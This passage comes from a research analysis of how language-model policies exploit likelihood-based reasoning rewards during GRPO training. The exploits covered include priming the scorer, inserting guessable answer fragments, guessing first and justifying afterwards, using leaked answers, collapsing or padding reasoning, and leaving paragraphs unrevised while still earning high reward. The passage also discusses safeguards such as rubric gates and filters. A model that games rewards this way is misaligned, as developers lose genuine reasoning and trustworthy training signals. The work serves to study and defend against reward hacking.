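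This is a good argument about cues that work the same way on every equation, since fine-tuning can learn those, but it is weaker as an upper limit on priming. One fine-tuned scorer reached 0.200, and more data or a better training recipe might have raised that. Tripling the nearby text already gave 0.164 without any fine-tuning. The predictor can also pick an expression from anywhere in its 10,000 characters, while the fine-tuned scorer can use only the text in its own prompt. Choosing the expression that will recur is arguably a forecast in itself, so priming and forecasting aren't sharply distinct.

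Ranard names two exploits that the control does not prevent. One is a peculiar string, of the kind token search looks for, that works on the scorer in a way no natural fine-tuning would reproduce. The other is a real forecast with priming added.

The combined strategy matters more for training, because GRPO compares rollouts with each other, not with the fine-tuned scorer. Suppose one rollout's forecast earns a lift of 0.28, and another rollout makes the same forecast, adds a reminder of the paper's notation, and earns 0.30. Both beat the control's 0.200, but training would still favour the one with the reminder. Ranard's result is good evidence that GPT-5.5's forecasts contain information about the endings, but it doesn't measure how much of their lift comes from priming, or how much priming a policy would add under training. He told the predictors to write only the continuation, and none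 of them had trained on this score.

### Why subtracting a baseline leaves priming in place

RLPR's no-reasoning baseline might seem to remove priming, but subtracting it leaves the differences between rollouts unchanged. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the group's average and b is the baseline, then

(rᵢ − b) − (r̄ − b) = rᵢ − r̄

Subtracting the same baseline from every reward in a group changes neither the differences between rewards nor their standard deviation, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages with or without it. *NOVER* proves the same for a relative gain, (Pᵢ − P_b) / P_b, where Pᵢ is the perplexity after rollout i and P_b is the perplexity without reasoning. Dividing by P_b rescales the differences between rollouts and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels too. The method therefore leaves the baseline out.

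To see what happens to priming, split each reward into a part sᵢ from solving the problem and a part uᵢ from priming. The difference from the group's average is then

(sᵢ − s̄) + (uᵢ − ū)

and b does not appear in it. The baseline prompt contains no restatement, so it can't measure how much a restatement helps. Priming cancels only if every rollout uses it to the same effect, and then it cancels without a baseline.

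RLPR's clipping at zero changes the advantages. In the following example, the baseline is 0.50. The last two rollouts contain the same reasoning, but the final one also restates the question and gains 0.02.

| Reward | Advantage with subtraction only | Advantage with subtraction and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.65 | −0.90 |
| 0.46 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.51 |

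Clipping removes the difference between the two weak rollouts, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises the restatement's benefit from 0.21 to 1.21. If all four rewards were below 0.50, clipping would set them all to zero, and training would not reinforce the restatement. Clipping can therefore block priming on prompts where no rollout beats the baseline and amplify it where only some do.

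Yu and colleagues also drop prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows a moving average during training. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good and four of them restate the question. If restating adds 0.02 to the reward, the standard deviation is 0.01, and if it adds 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1. In both cases, GRPO would give the rollouts that restate the question an advantage of about 1 and the others about −1. A threshold of 0.05 would drop the prompt in the first case and keep it in the second. The filter therefore stops small priming effects from producing full-sized updates when nothing else differs between rollouts. It doesn't stop large effects, or small ones when the rewards also vary for other reasons.

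Both steps improved accuracy. Removing the baseline lowered the trained model's score from 55.4 to 52.7 on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 54.1 on Minerva, a mathematics test. Removing the filter lowered the scores to 52.5 and 55.1. Since plain subtraction cancels under GRPO, any real benefit from the baseline probably came from the clipping. Accuracy doesn't show whether either step reduced priming.

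### A subject label as reasoning

The clearest sign of priming in training comes from *NOVER*. In some runs that used only the perplexity reward and a reward for correct formatting, the policy almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword naming the problem's discipline. Such a label could raise the probability the scorer gives to the right vocabulary without contributing any reasoning. *NOVER* attributes the collapse to a mismatch between the scorer and the changing policy. Regularly updating the scorer reduced the problem. The full method, which also rewards responses that reach a lower perplexity with fewer tokens, ran for over 200,000 steps without such a collapse.

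The collapse happened in training, but the explanation that the keyword earned its reward by priming the scorer is inferred. *NOVER* doesn't compare the keyword's effect on the reference answer with the effect of an empty slot, so the keyword may be what was left when the reasoning disappeared. There is even less evidence about restated questions. *NOVER* sorts reasoning from different stages of training into six patterns, such as decomposition and reflection, none of which is restating the question.

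## Putting pieces of the answer into the reasoning

Text from the reference answer would raise the reward far more than text from the question. But an ordinary policy never sees the reference answer, so it can include only what it works out or guesses. This still leaves some room for an exploit, because some parts of an answer are much easier to guess than others. If a question asks how fast a car is going, the policy can predict that the answer will end in "metres per second" without calculating the speed.

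Answer text can get into the reasoning in four ways. The policy may derive the answer and state it at the end, or guess it at the start and justify it afterwards. It may write only the easy parts, such as units, opening words and formatting. Or the reference answer may leak to the policy through the prompt or the training procedure.

### A derived answer stated at the end

Most reasoning ends with a statement of its result, which is often included in the scorer's input. In *GeneralThinker*, for example, if the policy writes "so the speed is 27 metres per second" just before the box for the final answer, the scorer can copy the number.

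Stating the result in the reasoning makes the reward behave much like an answer check, raising it a lot if the result is right and lowering it if the result is wrong. Here, stating the result is an exploit only if the designer wants valid reasoning, because once the scorer can copy the result, mistakes in earlier steps hardly affect the reward.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, compared two versions of a likelihood reward for training policies on long answers. In the first, the scorer read only the reasoning before the reference answer. In the second, it also read the policy's own complete answer. A judge model preferred the trained policy's paragraph revisions to the untrained model's in 57.8% of comparisons for the first version and 57.5% for the second. On medical questions, the figures were 54.2% and 54.3%. Giving the scorer a full answer to copy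 from therefore made no visible difference to answer quality.

In other projects, stating a derived answer is clearly an exploit. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a model to write "concepts" that guide how another model explores a problem. The first model could cheat by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer. After training, a judge model found the answer in only 0.44% of concepts, and 3% of the held-out problems had at least one concept that contained it.

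### A guess stated first and justified afterwards

A likelihood reward uses the probability of the reference answer after all of the reasoning, so it doesn't measure when the policy settled on its answer. If the reference answer is 27, a policy that guesses 27 at the start and then justifies it can earn as much reward as one that derives it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for matching the final answer encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because this always earns more than giving up. The paper doesn't test the conjecture with a training experiment. The argument also applies to the sequence-probability reward, which has the same expected value as an answer check. It is weaker for the log-probability reward, because a confident wrong guess can earn less with that reward than not settling on an answer.

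Guessing first can be part of useful reasoning if the policy substitutes its guess into the equation and rejects the guess when it fails. It becomes an exploit when the rest of the text only justifies the guess, because luck or what the policy had already learned, rather than the justification, then produces the reward.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measure when a model commits to an answer. After each step of the reasoning, they make the model begin its answer and compute

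C = Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability of v as the first token of the answer. C is zero when one token has all the probability, and more negative when the probability is spread over many tokens. They plot C against progress through the reasoning and take the area under the curve, which is high if the model commits early. The measure doesn't need the reference answer.

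They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using mathematics and code questions. They gave the models three kinds of shortcut and counted a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed with the shortcut available but failed without it. The table shows how well the measure ranked shortcut responses above faithful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the three models.

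| Shortcut | Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a given value | None | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| The answer placed in the prompt without explanation, for example as the question's number | GRPO with these prompts | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| A checker that also accepts some wrong answers, such as multiples of 5 | GRPO with this checker | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

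GPT-4o, which judged the responses from their text, did worse in every setting. The shortcut reasoning therefore often looked plausible on the page.

These results don't show that the measure can separate shortcuts from fast correct reasoning. A high C from the first step shows that the model committed to an answer early, which would also happen if it could solve an easy question straight away. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics questions, on which a model that reasons without shortcuts usually needs several steps to become confident.

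The measure also depends on the first token of the answer. If every answer starts with "The", C is close to zero from the beginning, whatever the model knows about the rest. Zhang and colleagues think the results on code are weaker because the answers are longer, which makes the model's final answer harder to estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing C with the per-token likelihood of the reference answer. On mathematics with Qwen2.5, this version scored 0.748 with the professor's note, 0.947 with the answer in the prompt, and only 0.100 with the faulty checker, where the shortcut led away from the reference answer. A likelihood reward is computed from the last point on this curve, so two rollouts that end at the same likelihood earn the same reward even if one committed to its answer much earlier. They trained their models with answer checks, so the claim that likelihood rewards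 train policies to guess first is still a prediction.

### Easy fragments without the decisive tokens

Suppose the reference answer is "The car's final speed is 27 metres per second", with one token for each word and digit. The digits 2 and 7 are decisive, and the other eight tokens are routine. Suppose also that when the reasoning contains nothing useful, the scorer gives each routine token a probability of 0.6 and each digit a probability of 0.05.

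The policy can write that the answer should have the form "The car's final speed is … metres per second". If the scorer copies this perfectly, the routine tokens become certain and the digits stay at 0.05:

sequence probability: 1⁸ × 0.05² = 0.0025

mean token probability: (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.81

log-probability: 8 × log 1 + 2 × log 0.05 = −5.99

The table compares this with reasoning that finds the speed, which raises each digit to 0.9.

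| Reasoning | Sequence probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.00004 | 0.49 | −10.08 |
| Fragments only | 0.0025 | 0.81 | −5.99 |
| Finds the speed, no fragments | 0.014 | 0.66 | −4.30 |
| Finds the speed and adds fragments | 0.81 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Under the mean-token-probability reward, adding the fragments scores higher than solving the problem, which would score only 0.68 even if it made both digits certain. The other two rewards are higher for solving the problem, but adding fragments also increases them. The fragments multiply the sequence probability by about 60 whether or not the speed is right. This barely changes the reward for a rollout without the right speed, but raises it from 0.014 to 0.81 for one with the right speed.

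With Ranard's floor of −2 on each token's log-probability, the fragments alone score −0.40 per token, slightly higher than the −0.43 for finding the speed.

The example depends on how predictable the routine tokens already are. Under the mean-token-probability reward, fragments earn more than finding the speed only if the routine tokens start with probabilities below about 0.79. Under the other two rewards (without the floor), the threshold is about 0.49. Teacher forcing often makes such tokens easy to predict even without the fragments. The fragments also have to match the wording of the reference answer, so they would help much less if that answer ended in "m/s".

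GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one finds the speed without fragments, four contain only fragments, and three contain nothing useful. Under the mean-token-probability reward, the fragment rollouts each get an advantage of 0.94, while the rollout that solved the problem gets −0.08. Under the sequence-probability reward, the successful rollout gets 2.55 and the fragment rollouts get −0.11. But if no rollout in the group finds the speed, the fragment rollouts get a positive advantage under all three rewards. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even the difference between 0.0025 and 0.00004 produces a full-sized update.

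### Long answers dilute the decisive tokens

In longer answers, the tokens that depend on the reasoning can be a much smaller share. Xu and colleagues inspected rollouts on their datasets and estimated that these were typically only 2% to 3% of the reference tokens, and often less than 1% for legal contracts.

They also worked out how averaging affects GRPO. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of one decisive token by δ, while the other tokens vary randomly with standard deviation σ. In an answer of t tokens, the decisive token changes the average by δ/t, and independent noise gives the average a standard deviation of about σ/√t. The contribution to the advantage is therefore roughly

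(δ/t) / (σ/√t) = δ / (σ√t)

If a fixed number of tokens carry the signal and the noise in different tokens is independent, the signal-to-noise ratio is five times smaller for a 250-token answer than for a 10-token one. If the noise is positively correlated, the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/t for long answers, where t is the number of tokens, which would make it about 25 times smaller. Fragments of the answer would probably produce correlated changes, since they make many routine tokens more likely at once.

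In one paragraph-revision example, Xu and colleagues compared two reasoning traces. In the first, the model correctly noticed that a section had moved, and in the second, it gave up. A plain average of the token scores ranked the second trace higher, because the first had made the token "2" in the reference less likely.

Their reward gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary more across the group of rollouts. Token j's weight is proportional to e^(ωσⱼ), where σⱼ is the standard deviation of its probability across the group and ω is between 1 and 2. They also clip each probability to a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.85. The table shows results before they added other safeguards. The first two columns show the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained policy to the untrained one, and the third shows a score for classifying contract clauses.

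| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per token | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 |
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 |
| Weighted by variation | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |

Mean token probability did better than log-probability here, although it is more vulnerable to fragments in the ten-token example. Xu and colleagues attribute the better result to the logarithm's sensitivity to very improbable tokens, which often come from differences in style. In long answers, the noise from these tokens may matter more than the incentive to add fragments.

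Weighting by variation doesn't necessarily pick out the tokens that depend on reasoning. In the ten-token example, suppose half the rollouts contain fragments and none finds the speed. Then only the routine tokens vary, not the digits. With ω = 2, the weighting raises the routine tokens' share of the reward from 80% to 86%. Clipping reduces what they gain, but GRPO's division restores the size of the update if the rollouts differ in no other way.

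Xu and colleagues observed a related failure in training. On the paragraph-revision task, the policy sometimes stopped making revisions but still earned high rewards. This happened with the weighted reward, before they added a rule that rejects groups of rollouts whose answers fail basic requirements of the task. A revised paragraph usually keeps much of the original wording, which is in the prompt, so many of its tokens were probably easy to predict without any work. The failure shows that a policy can earn a high reward without doing the task. It doesn't show that the policy learned to put fragments of the answer in its reasoning, which is still only a prediction from the reward formulas.

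### How much full and partial copies earn

Ranard's toy equations are a static test of how much parts of an answer help a scorer. In one of them, the hidden text is X + A + B. The scorer's prompt has the same layout as in his benchmark. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the scorer. The last two columns show the improvement over an empty slot as a share of the improvement from an exact copy.

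| Forecast | Log-probability per token | With floor | Share of exact copy's gain | Share with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: X + A + B | −0.008 | −0.008 | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered: X + B + A | −0.713 | −0.407 | 79% | 74% |
| Wrong symbol: X + Y | −3.238 | −0.900 | 2% | 42% |
| None | −3.305 | −1.543 | 0% | 0% |

The reordered forecast is mathematically equal to the answer, so it should score high. It loses reward mainly where the order differs. Once teacher forcing has supplied "X + A +", the scorer gives B a probability of 0.993, almost the same as the 0.998 it gives after an exact copy.

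The wrong-symbol forecast is closest to an easy fragment, because it contains the opening "X +" but neither A nor B. It doesn't help with the last symbol either, since after "X + A +" the scorer gives B a probability of 0.607 with the forecast and 0.644 without it. The forecast earns almost none of an exact copy's gain under the ordinary log-probability, but 42% of it with the floor. For a second equation, the shares are 3% and 38%. The floor therefore also reduces the penalty for getting the important part wrong.

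On real equations, GPT-5.5's forecasts earned about half the lift of a full copy of the true continuation, 0.298 per token against 0.569. This average could come from forecasting half of the equations almost exactly or from getting the easy half of each one right. The maximum score is 0, and 16.3% of the forecasts scored at least −0.10, which is some evidence of near-exact forecasts. Ranard treats the true continuation as a reference point, not a strict upper limit, since a strange string might exploit the scorer more effectively.

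Fragments of the answer may raise the score less on real equations than in the toy examples. In the two real examples that Ranard prints in full, the scores with an empty slot were already −0.40 and −0.57, compared with −1.54 for the toy equation, so there was less room for improvement.

### When the reference answer leaks

A model with access to the text it has to make likely can use much simpler methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker trained with the likelihood of a target text as its reward learned to repeat text. Unlike an ordinary policy, it had access to its target.

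A leak in the prompt gives the policy the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues created one by numbering each question with its answer. The model earned higher rewards than one trained on clean prompts, but its performance fell when they removed the number or made it misleading. In one case without the question number, the model correctly worked out 39 and then changed its answer to 28. This exploit appeared in training with an answer check, but a likelihood reward would encourage it too, because reading the answer from the prompt makes that answer more probable.

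*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses likelihood to detect leaks. It trains one model to rewrite questions so that a second model can answer them better. A judge model measures the perplexity of the true answer given the original question and given the rewritten one. If the perplexity drops by more than a set proportion, the rewriting model gets a penalty for leaking, although the same drop would earn a high likelihood reward. The size of the drop alone can't show whether the rewrite clarified the question or gave away the answer.

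The reference answer can also affect training without being in the policy's prompt. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a method in which a student model generates text from the prompt alone, while a teacher model is also given the reference answer. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Information about the reference answer can therefore reach the student through the teacher's probabilities, even though no term in the training objective directly rewards the student for giving that answer.

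*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a 2026 review of self-distillation, describes the resulting leakage as shortcuts that the student learns in training but can't use at test time. It cites an experiment with a stronger teacher in which the student scored 59.5 on the C-Eval benchmark when the teacher read the final answer and 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information. However, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked how often a student revealed such privileged information on TauBench and found no increase during training.

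## Shortening, emptying or padding the reasoning

A policy can change its reward by listing options, restating the question or writing answer fragments, but also by writing less or stretching the same reasoning over more tokens. The evidence from training is much clearer for these last two strategies than for the others. In several experiments, the reasoning almost disappeared.

### Reasoning that vanished on long answers

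Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on short-answer mathematics questions and on two datasets with mostly long answers, about 50,000 theorem proofs and about 50,000 open-ended instructions. For the two long-answer datasets, they used groups of four rollouts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models to give the reference answer without reasoning. Each cell below gives the average reasoning length in tokens, then the perplexity of the reference answer. The lengths include formatting, so they are 5 tokens for the models without reasoning.

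| Model and dataset | Untrained | Log-probability reward | Sequence-probability reward | JEPO | Fine-tuned without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 / 3.62 | 9 / 3.04 | 470 / 3.62 | 34 / 3.04 | 5 / 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 / 3.27 | 5 / 2.77 | 225 / 3.27 | 14 / 2.78 | 5 / 2.77 |
| Llama, instructions | 134 / 3.85 | 14 / 2.56 | 59 / 4.84 | 15 / 2.57 | 5 / 2.56 |
| Qwen, instructions | 84 / 4.04 | 17 / 2.44 | 17 / 3.66 | 17 / 2.45 | 5 / 2.44 |

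Training with the log-probability reward ended at about the same perplexity as fine-tuning without reasoning. For Llama on proofs, the answer's average log-probability per token was −1.1124 whether it was computed from single rollouts or from the probability averaged over 32 rollouts, so any text remaining before the answer hardly affected the answer's probability. The improvement must have come almost entirely from the part of the update that trains the policy to give the reference answer.

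The sequence-probability reward left the reasoning on proofs intact because it gave the policy almost no training signal. Before training, Llama's log-probability on proofs averaged −1.29 per token, which gives a 200-token proof a sequence probability of about 10⁻¹¹². The leave-one-out method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so differences between rewards that small have practically no effect. The same reward did shorten the reasoning on instructions, perhaps because some of those answers are short enough for their probabilities to provide a usable signal.

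On the short-answer questions, log-probability training also shortened the reasoning at first, but the length then recovered. Llama's reasoning on MATH went from 327 tokens before training to 299 at the end, and Qwen's went from 222 to 381.

### Why shorter reasoning scored higher

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that the untrained models predicted the reference answer better after shorter reasoning. To check, they took 100 random problems from a dataset, had the untrained Llama write 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each, and correlated the length of the reasoning with the log-probability of the answer.

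On proofs, the correlation between reasoning length and the proof's likelihood was slightly positive when all the reasoning was pooled, but clearly negative when computed within each problem and then averaged. This can happen if the problems that draw longer reasoning also have more predictable proofs. Training compares rollouts only with others for the same problem, so the negative correlation pushes the policy towards shorter reasoning.

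On MATH, both versions of the correlation were negative for the log-probability, which fits the early dip. For the plain probability, the average within-problem correlation was slightly positive, and training with the sequence-probability reward produced no dip.

This accounts for the start of the decline but not for the lack of recovery on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two further hypotheses. The first is that long reasoning takes longer to train, because the algorithm has to identify which of many tokens made a difference. If so, a penalty on short reasoning should have helped, but it didn't. The second is that the model can do the necessary computation internally while it writes a long answer, so separate reasoning adds little. They did not test this, but suggest using datasets with answers of intermediate length to look for a transition.

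### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies on the long-answer datasets. The first was a stronger KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the untrained model. Another was a penalty on reasoning shorter than a threshold:

penalty = r × min(L − L₀, 0)

Here L is the length of the reasoning and L₀ is the threshold, which they set at 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. They chose r so that the penalty roughly cancelled what the policy had gained by shortening its reasoning over the first 40 steps. Both penalties kept the reasoning longer, but the reference answers became less probable than without a penalty. Any text that is long enough avoids a length penalty, whether or not it is useful.

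The third remedy, a "warm start", addressed the possibility that the models were not used to writing a proof after reasoning. The untrained Llama predicted a proof better straight after the question than after its own reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore had it write reasoning for the training questions and fine-tuned it to give the reference answers after that reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. When they then trained it on likelihood rewards, its reasoning still shrank but settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. Its perplexity stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned without reasoning.

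Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs with JEPO. Their 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuned models did, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the critical difference was the amount of training, since Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger, and a penalty for breaking the required format may have helped stabilise their output.

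JEPO's formula may also put less pressure on the model to shorten its reasoning. Suppose three of four rollouts give a proof log-probabilities of −300, −306 and −306, and the fourth gives it −360. The ordinary log-probability reward gives the fourth rollout a leave-one-out advantage of −56. JEPO gives it a credit of only −0.29, about the same as the two at −306, because none of these three adds much to the group's average probability. JEPO therefore penalizes long reasoning far less when it makes the proof much less likely. This might explain why Llama kept 34 tokens of reasoning on proofs with JEPO and only 9 with the ordinary reward, although 34 tokens is still very little.

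Tang and colleagues report that the reasoning for long answers tended towards a high-level outline, so some of it survived, but how much it helped is less clear. When they removed the part of the update that trains the reference answer, the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off at a worse likelihood. They note that this part trains the answer after many different pieces of reasoning, which adds variety that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Some of JEPO's advantage could come from that variety rather than from the content of the reasoning.

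### Exploit or correct response

Dropping the reasoning fits the definition of an exploit, because it raised the reward without improving the reasoning. But the reward wasn't misleading in the usual way, because the reference answers did become more probable on held-out questions. If the original reasoning made the proofs harder to predict, a policy that removes it is optimizing the reward as specified. Apart from the resources spent on training, the designer has lost something only if they wanted a model that reasons about proofs, which this one no longer does, rather than one that just makes them likely.

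The reasoning was probably not useless in principle. On MATH, longer reasoning also went with lower log-probabilities at the start, yet the trained policies ended with long reasoning and far higher accuracy than models fine-tuned without it. The partial success of the warm start suggests that some of the initial harm came from unfamiliarity. A likelihood reward also penalises reasoning that leads to a valid proof different from the reference, so the scores it gives long reasoning depend partly on wording.

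Fine-tuning without reasoning can be a weak baseline when judged by quality instead of likelihood. Xu and colleagues found that a judge model preferred a fine-tuned model's paragraph revisions to the untrained model's in only 43.1% of comparisons, while their own method, Direct Reasoning Optimization, reached 63.7%. They used a different task and model, so their result doesn't prove that reasoning would have helped with proofs. The most likely explanation is that the policies responded correctly to the reasoning they had at the start, and so lost the chance to learn better reasoning.

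The policies of Xu and colleagues kept their reasoning. On paragraph revision, the average output (reasoning and answer together) grew from about 900 tokens to 1,900 with Direct Reasoning Optimization and to 1,700 with the mean-token-probability reward. The same kind of reward had almost emptied the reasoning in the long-answer experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, which already reasoned before answering, and their update didn't train the model directly on the reference answer. Either difference could explain the contrast, but no experiment separates them. On contracts, outputs shrank from 2,700 tokens to 1,900 while the classification score rose from 68.1 to 84.5, so shorter output alone isn't a sign of an exploit.

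### Revisions that changed nothing

Reasoning can also become empty without becoming short. In the paragraph-revision task, the policy reads a paragraph and reviewers' comments, reasons about what to change, and writes a new version. In some runs, a policy trained with only the weighted likelihood reward stopped revising. In one of these runs, the randomness of the policy's output rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, so it had nearly stopped trying alternatives. Xu and colleagues explain that when the policy fails to find good edits, leaving the paragraph unchanged gives the highest reward available.

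GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four rollouts all leave the paragraph unchanged and earn 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804, they get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Xu and colleagues observed groups like this, in which no rollout made a meaningful revision but the advantages still ranked them.

Their weighting by variation addresses a different weakness, which is that the few tokens that depend on the reasoning get diluted. They tested it in a simulation with groups of 16 rollouts and answers of 25 to 750 tokens, measuring how closely the advantages followed the tokens that mattered. The average log-probability did worst, the average probability somewhat better, and the weighted reward best, especially when fewer than 10% of the tokens mattered. In training on paragraph revision, the weighted reward took 96 steps to match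 the best result of the plain average, which took 288.

Weighting doesn't show whether a group contains any acceptable answer, and it can amplify small differences when the rollouts are nearly equal. Without other safeguards, performance eventually collapsed with both the weighted and unweighted rewards, slightly earlier with the weighted one.

### Gates and filters

To stop training on groups of failed answers, Xu and colleagues added rubric gates. For each question, the model writes up to ten yes-or-no requirements that a correct answer must meet, and the training program checks that the reference answer meets them all. A group of rollouts then has to pass two checks:

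- At least one rollout in the group must meet each requirement.
- The quarter of the rollouts with the highest likelihood rewards must each meet at least 60% of the requirements.

In a group of 16 rollouts with five requirements, the four highest-scoring rollouts would each have to meet at least three requirements. If the group fails either check, the program discards it but keeps the question for later. A group of unchanged paragraphs fails if any requirement calls for a change. The second check covers groups in which a few rollouts revise the text properly but the unrevised ones score highest.

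They also added a filter that selects questions before training. For each question, it takes the 10% of reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between rollouts and averages their standard deviations. Questions with a low average give the algorithm little to compare, so the filter drops most of them. It kept 18% of the paragraph-revision questions and 16% of the medical ones.

The table adds the parts one at a time. The first two columns again give the judge's preference rate over the untrained model, and the last gives the classification score.

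| Training | Paragraph revision | Medical questions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 |
| Clipping added | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 |
| Weighting added | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
| Rubric gates added | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| Filter added | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 |

The gates helped most on paragraph revision, where the collapse had occurred and where they rejected 19.6% of groups. They did little for contracts, whose structured output is hard to cover with simple requirements. With the full method, answers to unseen paragraph-revision questions met 81.4% of requirements, up from 46.2%.

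Xu and colleagues also tried turning the same requirements into a reward by averaging a rubric score with the weighted likelihood reward. This did not work, because the policy again stopped revising, and the preference rate on paragraph revision was only 54.6%. A gate removes a group in which every rollout fails, but a combined score still ranks those rollouts, so the algorithm learns from them.

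The gates check only the final answer, so they can't catch empty reasoning followed by an acceptable answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning can still raise the probability of the reference answer and earn a reward.

### A score that improves with length

A reward formula can also favour padding. *NOVER* scores reasoning by the perplexity of the reference answer, adjusted for the length of the reasoning:

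P = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / (n × N)], with N = max(1, 1 + log L)

L is the number of reasoning tokens, and a lower P is better. N is meant to offset a length bias in perplexity. If longer reasoning tends to make the reference answer less likely, as it did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' untrained models, N counteracts the pressure to shorten. But N depends only on the number of tokens, so it also improves the score of reasoning that contributes nothing.

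The size of the effect can be calculated from the formula, using natural logarithms, but these figures are not measurements. Suppose the reference answer has an average loss of 2 nats (natural-log units) per token. With 100 tokens of reasoning, N is about 5.61 and P is exp(2 / 5.61), or 1.43. With 1,000 tokens, N is about 7.91 and P falls to 1.29, even though the answer is no more probable. With the longer reasoning, the loss could rise to 2.82 and P would still be 1.43.

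This effect is large compared with the differences the score has to detect. In *NOVER*'s example about cholesterol, the good response has a perplexity of 1.406 and the bad one has a perplexity of 1.516. If the bad response had 200 tokens of reasoning, padding it to about 800 without changing the loss would make its score equal to the good one's.

The training reward is based on each rollout's rank by P within its group, not on P itself. For open-ended tasks, the best rollout gets 1 and the reward falls in equal steps down the ranking. For tasks with one correct answer, only the best rollout gets a reward. Ranking ignores how much P differs between rollouts, so a small improvement from padding can be enough to rank first.

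*NOVER* adds an efficiency reward, which is the share of the other rollouts that have both a higher P and more reasoning tokens than the rollout being scored. The next table shows both rewards for four rollouts that each give the answer a loss of 2.

| Reasoning tokens | P | Rank reward | Efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.43 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.37 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 400 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0 |
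| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0 |

The efficiency reward is zero for every rollout, because each longer rollout has a lower P but more tokens. The longest rollout therefore still earns the highest reward. The efficiency reward gives a bonus for reasoning that is both shorter and better, but it doesn't penalise padding. The 100-token rollout would need a loss below about 1.42 to beat the 1,000-token one. At a loss of 1.3, its P would be 1.26, and it would earn the full rank and efficiency rewards.

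### Explosion and collapse in training

*NOVER* describes a "curse of proxy", in which a policy can exploit an imprecise stand-in for the intended reward. When training used only the rank reward and a reward for correct formatting, some runs ended in a "reasoning explosion" of overlong, garbled text that broke the required format. In others, the reasoning collapsed to little more than a subject label.

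The length adjustment would encourage the explosion, but *NOVER* attributes both the explosion and the collapse to the mismatch between scorer and policy. The adjustment can't explain both failures, because it works against the collapse. By the formula, a three-token label would need a loss below about 0.75 to beat 100 tokens of reasoning with a loss of 2. None of the reported ablations removes the adjustment, so its part in the explosion remains a prediction. Ranking may have contributed to both failures, since the best rollout in a group earns the full reward even if every rollout is garbled or empty.

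The full method combined several changes and trained stably. Every 100 steps, the training program moved the scorer a tenth of the way towards the current policy. With this change alone, explosions still happened occasionally. Another version added the efficiency reward and a rule that gives the rank and efficiency rewards only to correctly formatted responses. Runs with these additions could partly recover from failures, but the failures kept recurring. *NOVER* credits the recovery to the zero reward for badly formatted responses, so it's unclear how much the efficiency reward contributed.

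Under the full method, a growing share of the reasoning also recalled facts or conclusions without working through them. *NOVER* interprets this as a sign that the efficiency reward taught the policy to skip redundant steps, but a policy that had learned to state a likely answer without checking it could produce the same pattern.

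## Why fluent exploits escape a gibberish-prefix search

A search for a universal content-free prefix can find nothing even when the scorer gives extra reward for hedging, lists, restated questions, answer fragments or missing reasoning. The argument has four premises. The search tries one fixed string for every question, while a policy can write different text for each. The scorer doesn't follow instructions in the prefix. Swapping single tokens rarely builds a phrase that works only as a whole. Finally, training reinforces text the policy already samples, which is almost never gibberish. Each premise has exceptions, and attacks on other kinds of scorer suggest how much those exceptions matter.

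### One string or a rule

A policy generates its reasoning from the question, so training changes a rule that turns questions into text. One such rule is "repeat the question", which produces a different string for each question. A prefix search misses this rule because it only compares fixed strings that stay the same for every question.

Let r(q, z) be the expected reward for writing z when the question is q, averaged over the reference answers that the question might have. Writing E for the average over questions, the best constant and the best rule satisfy

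max over c of E[r(q, c)] ≤ E[max over z of r(q, z)]

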